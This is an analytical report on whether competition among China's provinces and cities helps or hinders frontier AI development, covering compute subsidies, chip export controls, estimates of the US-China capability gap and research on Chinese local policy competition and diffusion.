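# Competition between China's provinces and cities and its effect on frontier AI capability

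## How Chinese local governments compete over AI, and what a frontier model requires

China's provinces compete with one another for artificial intelligence (AI) companies, data centres and researchers, as do its cities and counties. This competition, which economists call interjurisdictional rivalry, has already shaped the country's electric vehicle, solar panel and chip industries. Unlike those industries, the most capable AI models need an enormous amount of computing power in one place, and the United States restricts the sale to China of the chips that provide it. Some observers think local rivalry has helped Chinese developers come as close to the American leaders as they have. Others think it spreads scarce chips and people over too many places.

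### Local governments and what they bid with

China has five tiers of government. Below the centre are 31 provincial-level units, 333 prefectures (mostly cities together with the countryside around them), 2,853 counties and 40,497 townships, according to *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025), which traced the origin and spread of policies through 3.7 million Chinese documents. Townships mostly carry out what others decide, so it is the provinces, prefectures and counties that compete. At each tier a head of government, such as a mayor, works beside a Communist Party secretary. The Organization Department of the party's Central Committee manages appointments, evaluations, promotions and demotions at every level, so an ambitious mayor has good reason to care how superiors see the city.

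Local governments nevertheless have a good deal of freedom. Beijing keeps control of defence and foreign affairs but shares responsibility for most economic policy with lower levels of government, and most of its directives let them decide whether and when to take part. A city can also start its own policy. Other cities may copy it, and Beijing may then veto it, endorse it for wider trial or turn it into a national directive.

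Local governments also have a lot to offer companies. They sell the right to use urban land, which the state owns. They grant permits and subsidies, own firms that build and invest, and sponsor government guidance funds, which take stakes in companies and try to attract private capital. They have only partial control over electricity because central state companies run most of the grid, but they approve projects and bargain over prices and connections.

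In AI, they use these powers to attract model developers, data centres, researchers and official recognition. Their most distinctive tool is the compute voucher, a subsidy that pays part of a firm's bill for renting computing power. Vouchers typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 survey of Chinese AI policy. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, has offered up to $1.1 million. Beijing's city government refunds 40 per cent of the bill for Chinese-made computing power and 30 per cent for foreign. Hangzhou also pays developers a million yuan for making a model open source. Elsewhere, founders can get free offices and loan guarantees.

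Local governments also bid for central government support. The Ministry of Science and Technology designates innovation zones and national laboratories, and cities compete for these designations. The 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) National AI Industry Investment Fund requires provinces to contribute matching money, and provinces that do so then need to show results for it.

### What it takes to train a frontier model

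A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capability is at or near the highest of its time. Developers make one in a training run, a single continuous computation that produces the model from data. In many small steps, the computation adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Compute is the processing power this takes, mostly from specialised AI chips. No single chip is nearly fast enough, so developers spread each step over thousands of chips, which must exchange results over very fast links before the next step can begin. A set of chips linked in this way is a cluster, and a cluster too small for a frontier training run is subscale.

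The number of chips a training run needs equals the run's total operations divided by the operations one chip can complete in the time allowed. Nvidia's H100, a standard American AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at sixteen-bit precision, long the usual format for training. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that peak, a reasonable assumption, one H100 completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many models from 2025 and earlier, and its estimates imply the following cluster sizes.

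| Model | Developer | Estimated operations in training | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1,400 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, US | 6.6 × 10^25 | 21,000 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | 5.0 × 10^26 | 161,000 |

Epoch AI labels the estimates for Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but the differences are too large for that to affect the comparison. A cluster of 1,500 good chips could have trained a leading Chinese model in 2025 but would have been far too small for the largest American ones. Whether a city's cluster is too small therefore depends on the training run, and the requirement is rising. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters for Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026,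 almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. Developers also need chips for experiments before a final run and for serving customers afterwards, which the table leaves out.

More compute does not guarantee a better model. DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and xAI's Grok 3 scores 138.7, although Grok 3 took almost ninety times as much computation to train. DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason at length before answering, which raises scores on hard problems. Such ideas come from researchers, and few people have run training at this scale.

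A frontier model also requires data and money. Some of the data now comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. In a joint report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that Chinese developers had extracted from American models. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index figures cited in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). The vouchers look small by comparison. By the arithmetic above, a training run on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 2.4 million chip-hours, which would cost nearly $5 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Hangzhou's largest voucher would cover less than a quarter of that, and a standard voucher about 4 per cent.

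Chinese officials often state a region's computing capacity in EFLOPS, or quintillions (10^18) of operations a second. The figure means little unless they also state the numerical precision, because chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. American Affairs equates the 190 EFLOPS projected for Guizhou province in 2026 with about 47,000 H100s doing low-precision work. If the figure referred to sixteen-bit operations, it would be equivalent to about 190,000 H100s.

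### Why chips are scarce in China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese developers have had two main ways around the shortage. One is to use domestic chips, which takes extra engineering time. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that domestic chips often run on different software systems, so developers must adapt their models to each. The other is to rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, particularly in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

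A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop firms from evading existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries, according to the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide companies headquartered in China with "significant" compute (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, fewer than DeepSeek-V3 would have needed for a 90-day run. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

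Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release date for its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could delay the release into 2027.

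Some of the compute behind China's best models has been in Johor or Jakarta, so Chinese local governments deserve neither credit nor blame for it. If Chinese developers lose access to compute abroad, the clusters inside China will matter more, and so will decisions about where to put them.

### How far Chinese models are behind

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, most recently put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at around 3 per cent, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026. China Daily reported the figure on 9 October. The same measure was 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. Chinese models also took two places in the global ranking of LiveBench, a public test of language models, in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These percentages are differences in performance scores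 and cannot be converted directly into a time lag.

CAISI (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the best source for an estimate in months with a published method. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. It borrowed its method from the theory of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI fitted these quantities to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to software engineering, cyber security, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The American model of similar ability was GPT-5, then eight months old. DeepSeek's own published test results suggested a lag of only about two months.

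CAISI's results also show how a few per cent and many months can both be correct estimates of the gap. On a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. Scores cannot differ by much on a test where every good model is near the maximum, so an average that relies heavily on such tests will make the models look about equal.

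Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, after CAISI's evaluation. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), judged it likely the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that it came first in a ranking of front-end coding, the writing of the visible part of websites, but solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test, far behind the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated its overall lag at four months or more, with a median guess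 of six.

Epoch AI, which has the longer record, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. It later found that the best open-weight models of 2026, from any country, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University gives a figure of two to three months. The estimates based on broad testing suggest a gap of roughly four to eight months. The true value for late 2026 is probably nearer the lower end, unless the loss of foreign compute widens the gap again.

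### Two claims and what to compare them with

The case for local competition is that nobody knew in advance which firms, subsidies or technical approaches would produce good models, and a country that tries many at once is more likely to find one that works. Local officials know their own firms and universities better than a ministry does. A failed scheme costs one city its money, while other cities can copy a successful one, and a company that dislikes its treatment can threaten to move. Luo and colleagues studied policy in general and found that 82 per cent of the policies in local governments' portfolios between 2004 and 2020 began as local initiatives. They also found that industrial policies that spread without central involvement suited local conditions better and did more for output, patents and exports. In AI, according to American Affairs, the provinces that found useful specialities,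 such as Guizhou with its cheap hydroelectric power, did so without instructions from Beijing.

The argument against rivalry is that it scatters chips. Many cities can use the same good policy at once, but a chip can be in only one place, and a thousand chips in each of twenty cities do not make a cluster of twenty thousand. An official who needs a visible achievement within one term will want a data centre in the home city, however small, and will bid for the same companies and researchers as other officials. In most industries such duplication wastes money, which China can replace, but in AI it would waste chips, which export controls prevent China from replacing. Xi Jinping complained in July 2025 that every province seemed to be choosing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Rivalry may also hinder the spread of good policies. Luo and colleagues found that officials competing for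 the same promotions were reluctant to adopt one another's ideas, although the researchers also calculated that centralisation did more harm than good.

Both arguments can be sound, because they concern different resources. How much each one matters depends on what would replace local rivalry in China. The two realistic alternatives are a single national programme and private firms competing without local government support, not an ideal arrangement in which the best research team has every chip in a single cluster.

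Competition among private companies would divide China's compute even without local subsidies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi all develop their own models and would still bid against one another for chips and people. Rival companies in the United States also divide the country's compute, but each has so much that the division does less harm. Local governments are therefore responsible only for any further division they cause, for instance by building clusters that no leading developer wants to rent.

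A national programme could pool the chips, but someone would have to decide who uses them and for what. Chinese experts disagree on this. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu want to build ever larger language models, while others expect more from robots that learn in the physical world, or from applying existing models throughout industry. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not yet settled on any of these approaches. A programme that chose badly would concentrate the country's chips on the wrong project, with no experiments in other cities to reveal the mistake.

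Export controls would limit the supply of chips under all three arrangements, so the lag behind the United States is not enough to show how much rivalry has reduced China's frontier capability. When a city buys a thousand chips and leaves half of them idle, China loses some frontier capability if a leading developer would otherwise have bought them. It loses none if a ministry's data centre would have bought them and used them no better, or if they are domestic chips that the factory made only because the city ordered them.

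## The theory that local competition protects markets and rewards growth

Economists have argued since at least the 1950s that competition between local governments makes them serve their residents better. In the 1990s some of them used this idea to explain why China's economy had grown by about 9 per cent a year for fifteen years. The growth was puzzling because China had no independent courts and hardly any commercial law. Nothing obvious stopped the ruling party from reversing its reforms and seizing the profits, so investors should have stayed away. Montinola, Qian and Weingast (1995) argued in *Federalism, Chinese Style* that competition between local governments had partly substituted for the courts and constitutions that restrain governments elsewhere.

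### The five conditions

A government that can enforce contracts can also confiscate what people earn from them. A market therefore needs a government that is strong but cannot misuse its strength. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast, 1995) traces how England and the United States did this. *The mainstream economics interpretation of the local state and central-local relations* (Gomes, 2018), a critical review of this literature, explains the English case. The Crown had ruled by siding with the Tories against the Whigs until James II turned on the Tories too. The two groups then agreed on limits to royal power, and the central government could no longer enforce the guilds' restrictions throughout the country. New industries grew up in the north of England, where local authorities ignored those restrictions.

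Qian and Weingast (1997) argue in *Federalism as a Commitment to Reserving Market Incentives* that the state must credibly promise both not to take the gains of those who succeed and not to rescue those who fail. The second promise is easier to overlook. A government or firm that expects to be rescued if it overspends has a soft budget constraint, which gives it little reason to plan carefully.

Market-preserving federalism is the theory that competition between local governments makes both promises credible when five conditions hold. The table lists the conditions as Montinola and colleagues defined them. Its last column mostly follows a later survey of the field, Weingast's *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism* (2007).

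| Condition | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Each level of government has defined powers | The system is not federal at all |
| Local authority | Local governments have the main responsibility for their own economies | They cannot adapt policy to local needs or compete by improving it |
| Common market | The centre keeps goods, capital and workers free to move | Local governments can shelter favoured firms and exploit the rest |
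| Hard budgets | No government can count on rescue or borrow without limit | Failing firms and wasteful projects survive |
| Durability | The centre cannot change the division of powers on its own | It can threaten any locality that goes its own way |

A country's constitution is a poor guide to whether it meets these conditions. Argentina, Brazil and India all called themselves federal in 1995, but their central governments kept too much power over local economies to qualify. Montinola and colleagues thought China came close to meeting the conditions, though it has never called itself federal.

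### How competition disciplines local governments

Suppose a city imposes a heavy new fee on its manufacturers. Manufacturers elsewhere do not pay it, so they can charge less and take customers from the city's firms. Investors build their next factories in other cities, and workers follow the jobs. The city's tax revenue falls, and its officials must either drop the fee or govern a poorer city. Officials do not have to be honest or public-spirited for this to work, as long as they want revenue. It fails if the city can keep outside goods off its market, because the overcharged firms then keep their customers, or if a higher level of government makes up the lost revenue.

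The strength of the incentive depends on how much of any extra revenue a local government keeps. Weingast considers a country where *n* provinces pool their revenue *R* and share it equally, so each receives *R/n*. If one province's better policies raise the pool to *R* + 1, its own share rises by only 1/*n*, although it bore the whole cost of the improvement. One of Argentina's 23 provinces would get back about four centavos of each additional peso.

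China's provinces kept an average of 89 per cent of additional revenue between 1981 and 1992 under the contracts they negotiated with Beijing in the 1980s, according to calculations that Weingast cites. Mexican states kept 23 per cent in 1995, and Russian cities kept about 10 per cent. If a road cost 50 and brought in 100 of new tax, a Chinese province would have gained 39 by building it, while a Russian city would have lost about 40.

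Competition for investment also raises the opportunity cost of rescuing a failing firm, as Qian and Roland (1996) showed with a formal model in *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint*. A city that spends money on keeping a failing factory open cannot spend it on the roads and power lines that would attract a new one. When capital can move, the new factory will go elsewhere, so the city loses that investment as well as the money it spent on the rescue. Qian and Roland added that local governments face stricter budget limits when a central authority controls the money supply.

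Chinese townships and villages provided the best evidence for the theory. Their governments could not put up trade barriers and had little access to state banks, so they came closer to meeting the theory's conditions than cities or provinces did. In 1989 about three million of their enterprises went bankrupt or were taken over, while the state rescued almost every loss-making firm it owned. Township and village enterprises had at most 8 per cent of outstanding loans at the time but produced more than a quarter of industrial output, a share that rose to 30 per cent by 1993. The comparison is suggestive, but these firms also benefited from selling consumer goods that the planned economy had neglected.

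Local governments also learned from one another. In 1991 Shaanxi province copied Guangdong's open markets, freed 125 prices and withdrew 12,289 tax offices that had been obstructing internal trade. In the second half of that year, its revenue from business tax on commerce was 20 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Beijing circulated Shaanxi's documents to other provinces. Montinola and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked such cases to make the theory plausible and had not tested it on a representative sample.

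### Why a self-contained region can experiment

In 1993, Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu offered a related explanation by comparing planned economies to large companies. The Soviet Union resembled a company with one department for each function, because a single ministry ran each industry and its factories depended on suppliers thousands of kilometres away. If Soviet planners had let one region experiment with its ball-bearing factory, tractor plants across the country might have stopped. China, by contrast, resembled a company whose divisions each made a full range of products, so a province could lift price controls and any damage would mostly stay inside the province.

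Xu (2011) added in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* that local trials draw on local knowledge and meet less political opposition than a national reform. Xu wrote that almost all successful reforms of the previous three decades began as local experiments.

Failures could also be instructive. In 1989 the conservative province of Heilongjiang tried to hold down the prices of 383 goods by administrative means, at great public expense. Guangdong had freed the prices of the same goods, and they had fallen. Heilongjiang eventually gave up its scheme. Anecdotes like this cannot establish how often local trials find good policies, but researchers have since studied that question with much larger samples.

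Regions can experiment safely because each has its own version of everything, but this also means that they duplicate one another. Duplication costs little when regions are testing a rule about prices or a subsidy for start-ups. It costs more when every region needs its own steelworks, and more still when every region needs its own cluster of AI chips.

### Promotion as the prize

Career prospects, as well as revenue, could make officials care about growth. Xu described China as a regionally decentralised authoritarian system, in which local governments run most of the economy but Beijing controls appointments. On this view, regions compete largely because their officials' careers depend on it. The promotion tournament hypothesis is that superiors promote local officials according to how their jurisdictions perform against others.

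The promotion tournament explanation competes with the revenue explanation as much as it adds to it. Montinola and colleagues reported that officials in Guangdong no longer wanted promotion, because a lower post gave them more freedom and more money. The researchers took this as a good sign, since Beijing could not easily use such officials' careers to force them to abandon reform. A promotion tournament, however, works only if officials want promotion and Beijing controls who gets it.

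In 2005, Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou published the best-known evidence for the tournament. They studied the top leaders of China's provinces between 1979 and 1995 and found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's time in office mattered more than growth in a single year.

One objection is that well-connected officials may get both the fast-growing provinces and the promotions. In 2012, Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu examined the party ranks of Central Committee members and found no evidence that growth had raised them. Ties to senior leaders, education and the amount of revenue a province collected did affect rank. In 2018, Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan reconciled some of these results by finding that economic performance mattered more for promotion at lower levels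 of government than at higher ones. The lower levels matter a good deal for AI because many of the bidders for companies and data centres are cities and counties. Even if results don't bring promotion, an ambitious mayor who believes they do may still pursue them.

The hypothesis can apply to results other than economic growth. If superiors want to see AI, officials will compete to show it to them and will prefer kinds that are easy to count.

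A tournament also gives officials a reason to hold one another back. Suppose a mayor can buy a system from a local firm, which adds 5 to the city's economy, or a better one from a firm in a rival's city, which adds 6 at home and 3 in the rival's city. The country gains 9 if the mayor buys from the outside firm and 5 if the mayor buys locally. But the mayor gains only 3 on the rival by buying from outside and 5 by buying locally, so a mayor who cares most about promotion buys locally. Economists call this local protectionism.

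Fang, Li and Wu (2023), in *Tournament-Style Political Competition and Local Protectionism*, looked for this behaviour in Chinese cities between 2003 and 2019. They estimated every mayor's chance of promotion from personal characteristics, factional ties and the city's economic performance, and treated two mayors with similar chances as close competitors. When the gap between the chances of two mayors in the same province was one standard deviation wider, firms in one city won 3 per cent more procurement contracts from the other city's government, and investment between the cities was 4 per cent higher. There was no such effect between neighbouring cities on opposite sides of a provincial border, whose economies are just as closely linked but whose mayors do not compete for the same posts. This is good evidence that career incentives play a role. The distortion was greater near the end of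 a mayor's term and smaller when two mayors had political connections. The effects are not large, but mayors do seem to behave roughly as the example suggests.

### Did decentralisation cause the growth?

*Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?* (Cai and Treisman, 2006) is the most general critique of the theory. It reviewed claims that decentralisation had encouraged experiments, restrained the central government, motivated local officials and hardened firms' budget constraints, and that self-contained regions had made reform easier. Cai and Treisman found no convincing link between any of these and China's success. They argued instead that good policies emerged from a struggle in Beijing between leaders who favoured markets and leaders who did not, and that local pioneers mattered less than their patrons in that struggle.

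Defenders of the theory can cite Premier Li Peng's failed attempt to take back control of investment and finance after the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989. The governor of Guangdong refused to cooperate, and many other governors followed. But the episode supports Cai and Treisman nearly as well, because Deng Xiaoping, the country's most powerful politician, ended the deadlock by touring the south in 1992 and rallying support for reform, although he needed the provinces to do it.

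The timing of growth is also a problem for the revenue explanation. A 1994 tax reform raised the central government's share of revenue from about 22 per cent to 56 per cent, yet the economy kept growing at much the same pace for nearly two decades. This suggests that growth did not depend on provinces keeping the very high share of revenue they had in the 1980s. It does not refute the theory, because local governments could still gain money from growth, notably by selling land rights. The promotion tournament explanation is consistent with the continued growth, since Beijing controlled appointments both before and after the reform.

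Comparisons with other countries do not settle the matter either. India grew slowly while its central government made most economic decisions and faster once the states had more freedom, which Weingast counts in the theory's favour. Russia decentralised in the 1990s with poor results. Weingast would blame the small share of revenue that Russian cities kept, but another explanation is that Moscow, unlike Beijing, was too weak to punish local officials who preyed on business. Local competition appears to have helped China, mainly by spreading reforms once some leaders in Beijing were willing to tolerate them, but it is much harder to show that it was the chief cause of growth.

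Young (2000), in *The Razor's Edge*, argued that local governments had built up industries that duplicated one another, and that officials obstructed trade when competition between regions threatened those industries' profits. He concluded that reform had broken up the national market and pushed regions into producing things for which they were poorly suited.

There were many examples. In 1992, China made about 1.2 million vehicles in more than 126 assembly plants, an average of around 10,000 each, and almost every province had its own plant. One province reportedly refused to issue licence plates to unauthorised cars from outside the province. In Jiangxi, officials set up tax offices on the provincial border because richer neighbours were buying the province's pigs, and pig production fell sharply.

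Holz (2009), in *No Razor's Edge*, re-examined all five of Young's arguments and found the evidence for each fragile. China's figures looked normal for a large and fairly integrated economy when compared with those of the United States. Zhang and Tan (2005), in *Blunt to Sharpened Razor*, had already offered a way to reconcile the two positions. Product markets had not fragmented as Young feared, but officials who could no longer profit from controlling trade in goods had turned to capital and land. Young was therefore probably right about why officials build barriers but wrong about where they would last. Their location matters for AI because the industry depends heavily on land, finance, power and public contracts, all of which local governments influence.

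### How well the conditions fit the AI sector

In 2007 Weingast judged that China met nearly all of the five conditions, though some trade barriers remained and there was some doubt about whether the arrangement would last. China's AI sector in 2025 and 2026 fits the conditions less well.

China has a hierarchy of governments, though the boundaries between their powers are loose. Local governments also have considerable authority, as their vouchers and investment funds show. But a city has no say over export controls, and the national internet regulator decides whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public.

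The common market works better for finished models than for the resources used to build them. A company in Chengdu can use a model from Hangzhou over the internet, or download it if the developer has published the parameters, and tax offices cannot stop it at the provincial border. Researchers can also move fairly easily, since most cities are eager to register highly educated people as residents. But vouchers and free offices normally go to companies registered in the city that pays for them, and guidance funds have often required the firms they back to invest locally. Public contracts are probably another weak point. Fang and colleagues did not study AI separately, but a mayor choosing a model for the city's hospitals has the same reason to avoid a firm from a rival's city as officials making other purchases. Beijing's rules for a unified national market are meant to end such favouritism.

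Hard budgets are the condition furthest from being met. Beijing has said since 2014 that it will not rescue local governments. In November 2024, however, the national legislature approved a plan for them to replace 10 trillion yuan of off-the-books debt with official bonds, which carry lower interest and fall due later. The provinces still owe the money, so this was not a full rescue. But only cities with hidden debt benefited, including those that had borrowed recklessly. That may lead officials now deciding whether to borrow for a data centre to expect similar relief. The reward for success has also shrunk, because local governments keep only half of value-added tax and 40 per cent of corporate income tax.

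Developers face harder budgets than the governments that try to attract them. A voucher is a fixed sum that covers only a small part of a large training run, so it cannot keep a failing frontier developer in business for long. A local government has more reason to rescue a failing data centre that belongs to a local state company, because the government owns it, state banks have probably lent to it, and closing it would embarrass the officials who opened it. Budgets are therefore likely to be softest for these data centres, which hold the scarce chips.

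The durability of local autonomy is weak on paper. No court protects a province's powers, Beijing can veto a local policy, and the party can remove the officials responsible for it. It is hard to imagine a governor today openly refusing to cooperate, as Guangdong's did after 1989. Local autonomy persists mainly because Beijing depends on it. Local governments have long done most of China's public spending, nearly 70 per cent according to a 2002 World Bank estimate that Xu quotes, and the national AI fund needs their matching contributions. This dependence protects local governments more against neglect of their interests than against a deliberate decision to recentralise one industry.

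### What the theory predicts for AI

Montinola and colleagues also expected that if the common market, one of their conditions, is incomplete, some places will open up while others protect their own firms, and that protection should weaken as the open places pull ahead. This is fairly encouraging for AI applications, because a city that forces its hospitals to use a poor local model will have worse software than its neighbours, and people will notice.

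The theory also predicts that local competition can do harm when budgets are soft. In the 1980s and early 1990s, local governments could press the local branches of state banks to lend, so each of them financed too many projects. The result was inflation, which hurt everyone and which each province blamed on the others. Montinola and colleagues compared it to overgrazing on common land. Advanced chips present a similar problem, except that their supply is limited and cannot expand as the money supply did. When a city uses borrowed money to buy chips it does not need, other buyers, including the leading developers, pay more or wait longer, and the city has no reason to take that into account.

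Imitation can make matters worse when local governments lose little by failing. In 1991 China had 117 development zones, areas with tax breaks and infrastructure meant to attract investors. A year later it had about 2,700, only 95 of them approved by central government departments, according to *Federalism, Chinese Style*. Many zones lacked both the facilities and the location to attract much investment. Idle data centres may be a recent example of the same problem.

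Even if all five conditions held, the theory would have limited bearing on frontier models. It explains how an economy grows when many firms try many things and the failures close. Three million village enterprises could disappear in one year without stopping this growth, because each was small and others quickly took its place. Training a frontier model, by contrast, is a single investment so large that a country short of chips can make only a few at a time. China's 126 car plants were very small, but together they produced 1.2 million cars. If 126 cities each trained a model with an equal share of the country's compute, all 126 models would be weak.

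Competition could still concentrate the chips. In a genuine common market, clusters that no leading developer wanted would lose money, their owners would sell or rent out the chips, and the best developers would end up with more of them. This would work only if the owners had hard budgets, so that they could not afford to keep running at a loss, and if the chips were still worth having when they changed hands. It would also take time. A car maker could spend ten years driving out weaker rivals and still dominate the industry, but a model developer that waits even two years for enough chips will have missed several generations of models.

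## Whether local policy experiments work and spread

Shaanxi copied Guangdong successfully, and Heilongjiang's price controls failed. Judging how typical these cases are requires tracing thousands of policies, each from the first place that tried it to the last, which two teams have done using archives of Chinese government documents.

### How policies begin and travel

Each Chinese prefecture publishes an annual work report that begins with what it did in the previous year. Luo and colleagues collected policy names from these sections for 2004 to 2020, and ignored the plans that followed because many might never have happened. Research assistants and a language model removed slogans such as "Promoting Environmental Protection" and kept specific schemes, such as one that makes named officials responsible for the state of rivers. The researchers then searched for each name in documents going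 back to 1980, and treated the first government to use it as the policy's inventor and later ones as adopters.

Of the 115,679 policies identified, 82 per cent began locally. This figure counts each policy once, however many places used it. Central policies spread further, so local ones make up a smaller share of any one prefecture's policies. In a typical year, 63 per cent of a prefecture's policies had begun locally and had no endorsement from Beijing.

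Most local policies do not spread far. Nearly a third were never adopted outside the place that created them, and the average one reached fewer than four other places in its first three years, compared with about 16 prefectures for a central policy. The central government eventually adopted about a quarter of local policies, as national policy or for wider trial. Policies also spread slowly, taking an average of 5.4 years to reach half of the places that would ever adopt them and another four to reach the rest. At that pace, if a city had found a good way to support AI developers in 2023, half of the places that would eventually copy it would still not have done so by the start of 2028.

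Policies spread partly because of who promotes them, so a policy that spreads is not necessarily a good one. Prefectures with similar incomes had more similar policies, as one would expect if they were learning from results in places like their own. But Chinese officials often move between cities, which allowed Luo and colleagues to separate the official's influence from the place's. Individual officials accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in how inventive prefectures were, and the prefectures themselves for 6 per cent. When the party secretary who had introduced a policy left, the policy did not change, but its adoption elsewhere slowed by 42 per cent and did not recover in the following years. This is apparently because officials promote their policies while they can still take credit for them.

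Local leaders also take policies with them when they move. Fang, Li and Lu (2025) studied this with a separate dataset in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, though two of the three also worked on the study of mayors and public contracts. They used language models to sort three million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and identified 768,387 that concerned industrial policy, meaning measures to change an economy's mix of industries. When a leader moved from one city to another, the new city was about 10 per cent more likely to target an industry if the leader's old city had targeted it the year before.

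### The turn towards Beijing after 2013

After Xi Jinping took power in late 2012, the share of the average prefecture's policies that came from Beijing rose from about 30 per cent before 2013 to 42 per cent by 2020. Central policies also spread faster. A typical one had previously reached about ten prefectures within three years, and under Xi it reached nearly three times as many. Local governments also changed central policies less when they adopted them, so the wording of local documents became about twice as similar to Beijing's.

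Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to how officials were rewarded. Before 2013, an official who scored one standard deviation higher on an index of successful invention was 8 per cent more likely to win promotion. That advantage disappeared within three years, and officials who were quick to adopt central policies gained a similar one. Economic growth improved an official's chances of promotion throughout, though less in recent years.

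Fang and colleagues also found a turning point in 2013. Before then, a city's choice of industries had little to do with Beijing's once the researchers accounted for the province's choices, but afterwards the two were clearly related. Both teams used the same legal archive at Peking University, so their findings are not entirely independent. However, they measured different things, and both found a large change.

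Most local competition over AI has therefore taken place under the newer incentives. A mayor who builds a data centre because Beijing has prioritised computing power can expect more credit than one who invents an unusual scheme and waits for others to copy it.

### Do local governments choose better policies?

Luo and colleagues judged industrial policies by how well they suited the places that adopted them. Their main measure of fit compares a city's past investment with the country's:

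fit = (industry's share of investment in the city) ÷ (industry's share of investment nationwide)

Both shares cover the ten years before the policy. If software received 6 per cent of a city's investment and 3 per cent of the country's, a policy to promote software there would score 2. A second measure applies the same ratio to the industry's main suppliers, on the assumption that an industry grows more easily near the firms it buys from.

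The researchers tested whether fit mattered by comparing each industry in a city with the same industry elsewhere and with other industries in the same city, before and after the policy. This rules out explanations such as a national boom in the industry or a new mayor who helped the whole city. A policy whose fit was one standard deviation better led to 29 per cent more output, 32 per cent more exports and 19 per cent more patents. With the measure based on suppliers, the figures were only 8, 1 and 9 per cent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The advantage disappeared when the researchers calculated fit from the investments of state-owned companies alone. Private investors seem to have known better than state-owned companies which industries would do well in a city.

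Policies from Beijing fitted local conditions about 20 per cent less well than local policies did. Wind power is an example. Wind farms first multiplied in the north-west, where land was cheap and the wind strong. After Beijing began to promote them aggressively, provinces with much weaker wind, such as Hunan and Hubei, hurried to build their own. Many of these wind farms had no suitable transmission lines, ran well below capacity and were eventually abandoned.

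Local rivalry can also lead a city to choose a policy that suits it poorly. Shanghai auctioned car licence plates to limit traffic and spent the proceeds on public transport. When Beijing's city government limited plates in 2011, it held a free lottery instead, which gave many plates to people who had little need for a car. City officials said auctions would hurt the poor, but many observers suspected the officials did not want to copy Shanghai. More generally, two cities had less similar policies when their leaders had similar backgrounds and so were likely to compete for the same posts. The effect was small, as a one-standard-deviation increase in the leaders' similarity reduced the similarity of their policies by 0.2 per cent. But cities whose leaders compete most closely also tend to have similar economies, so they have the most to learn from each other.

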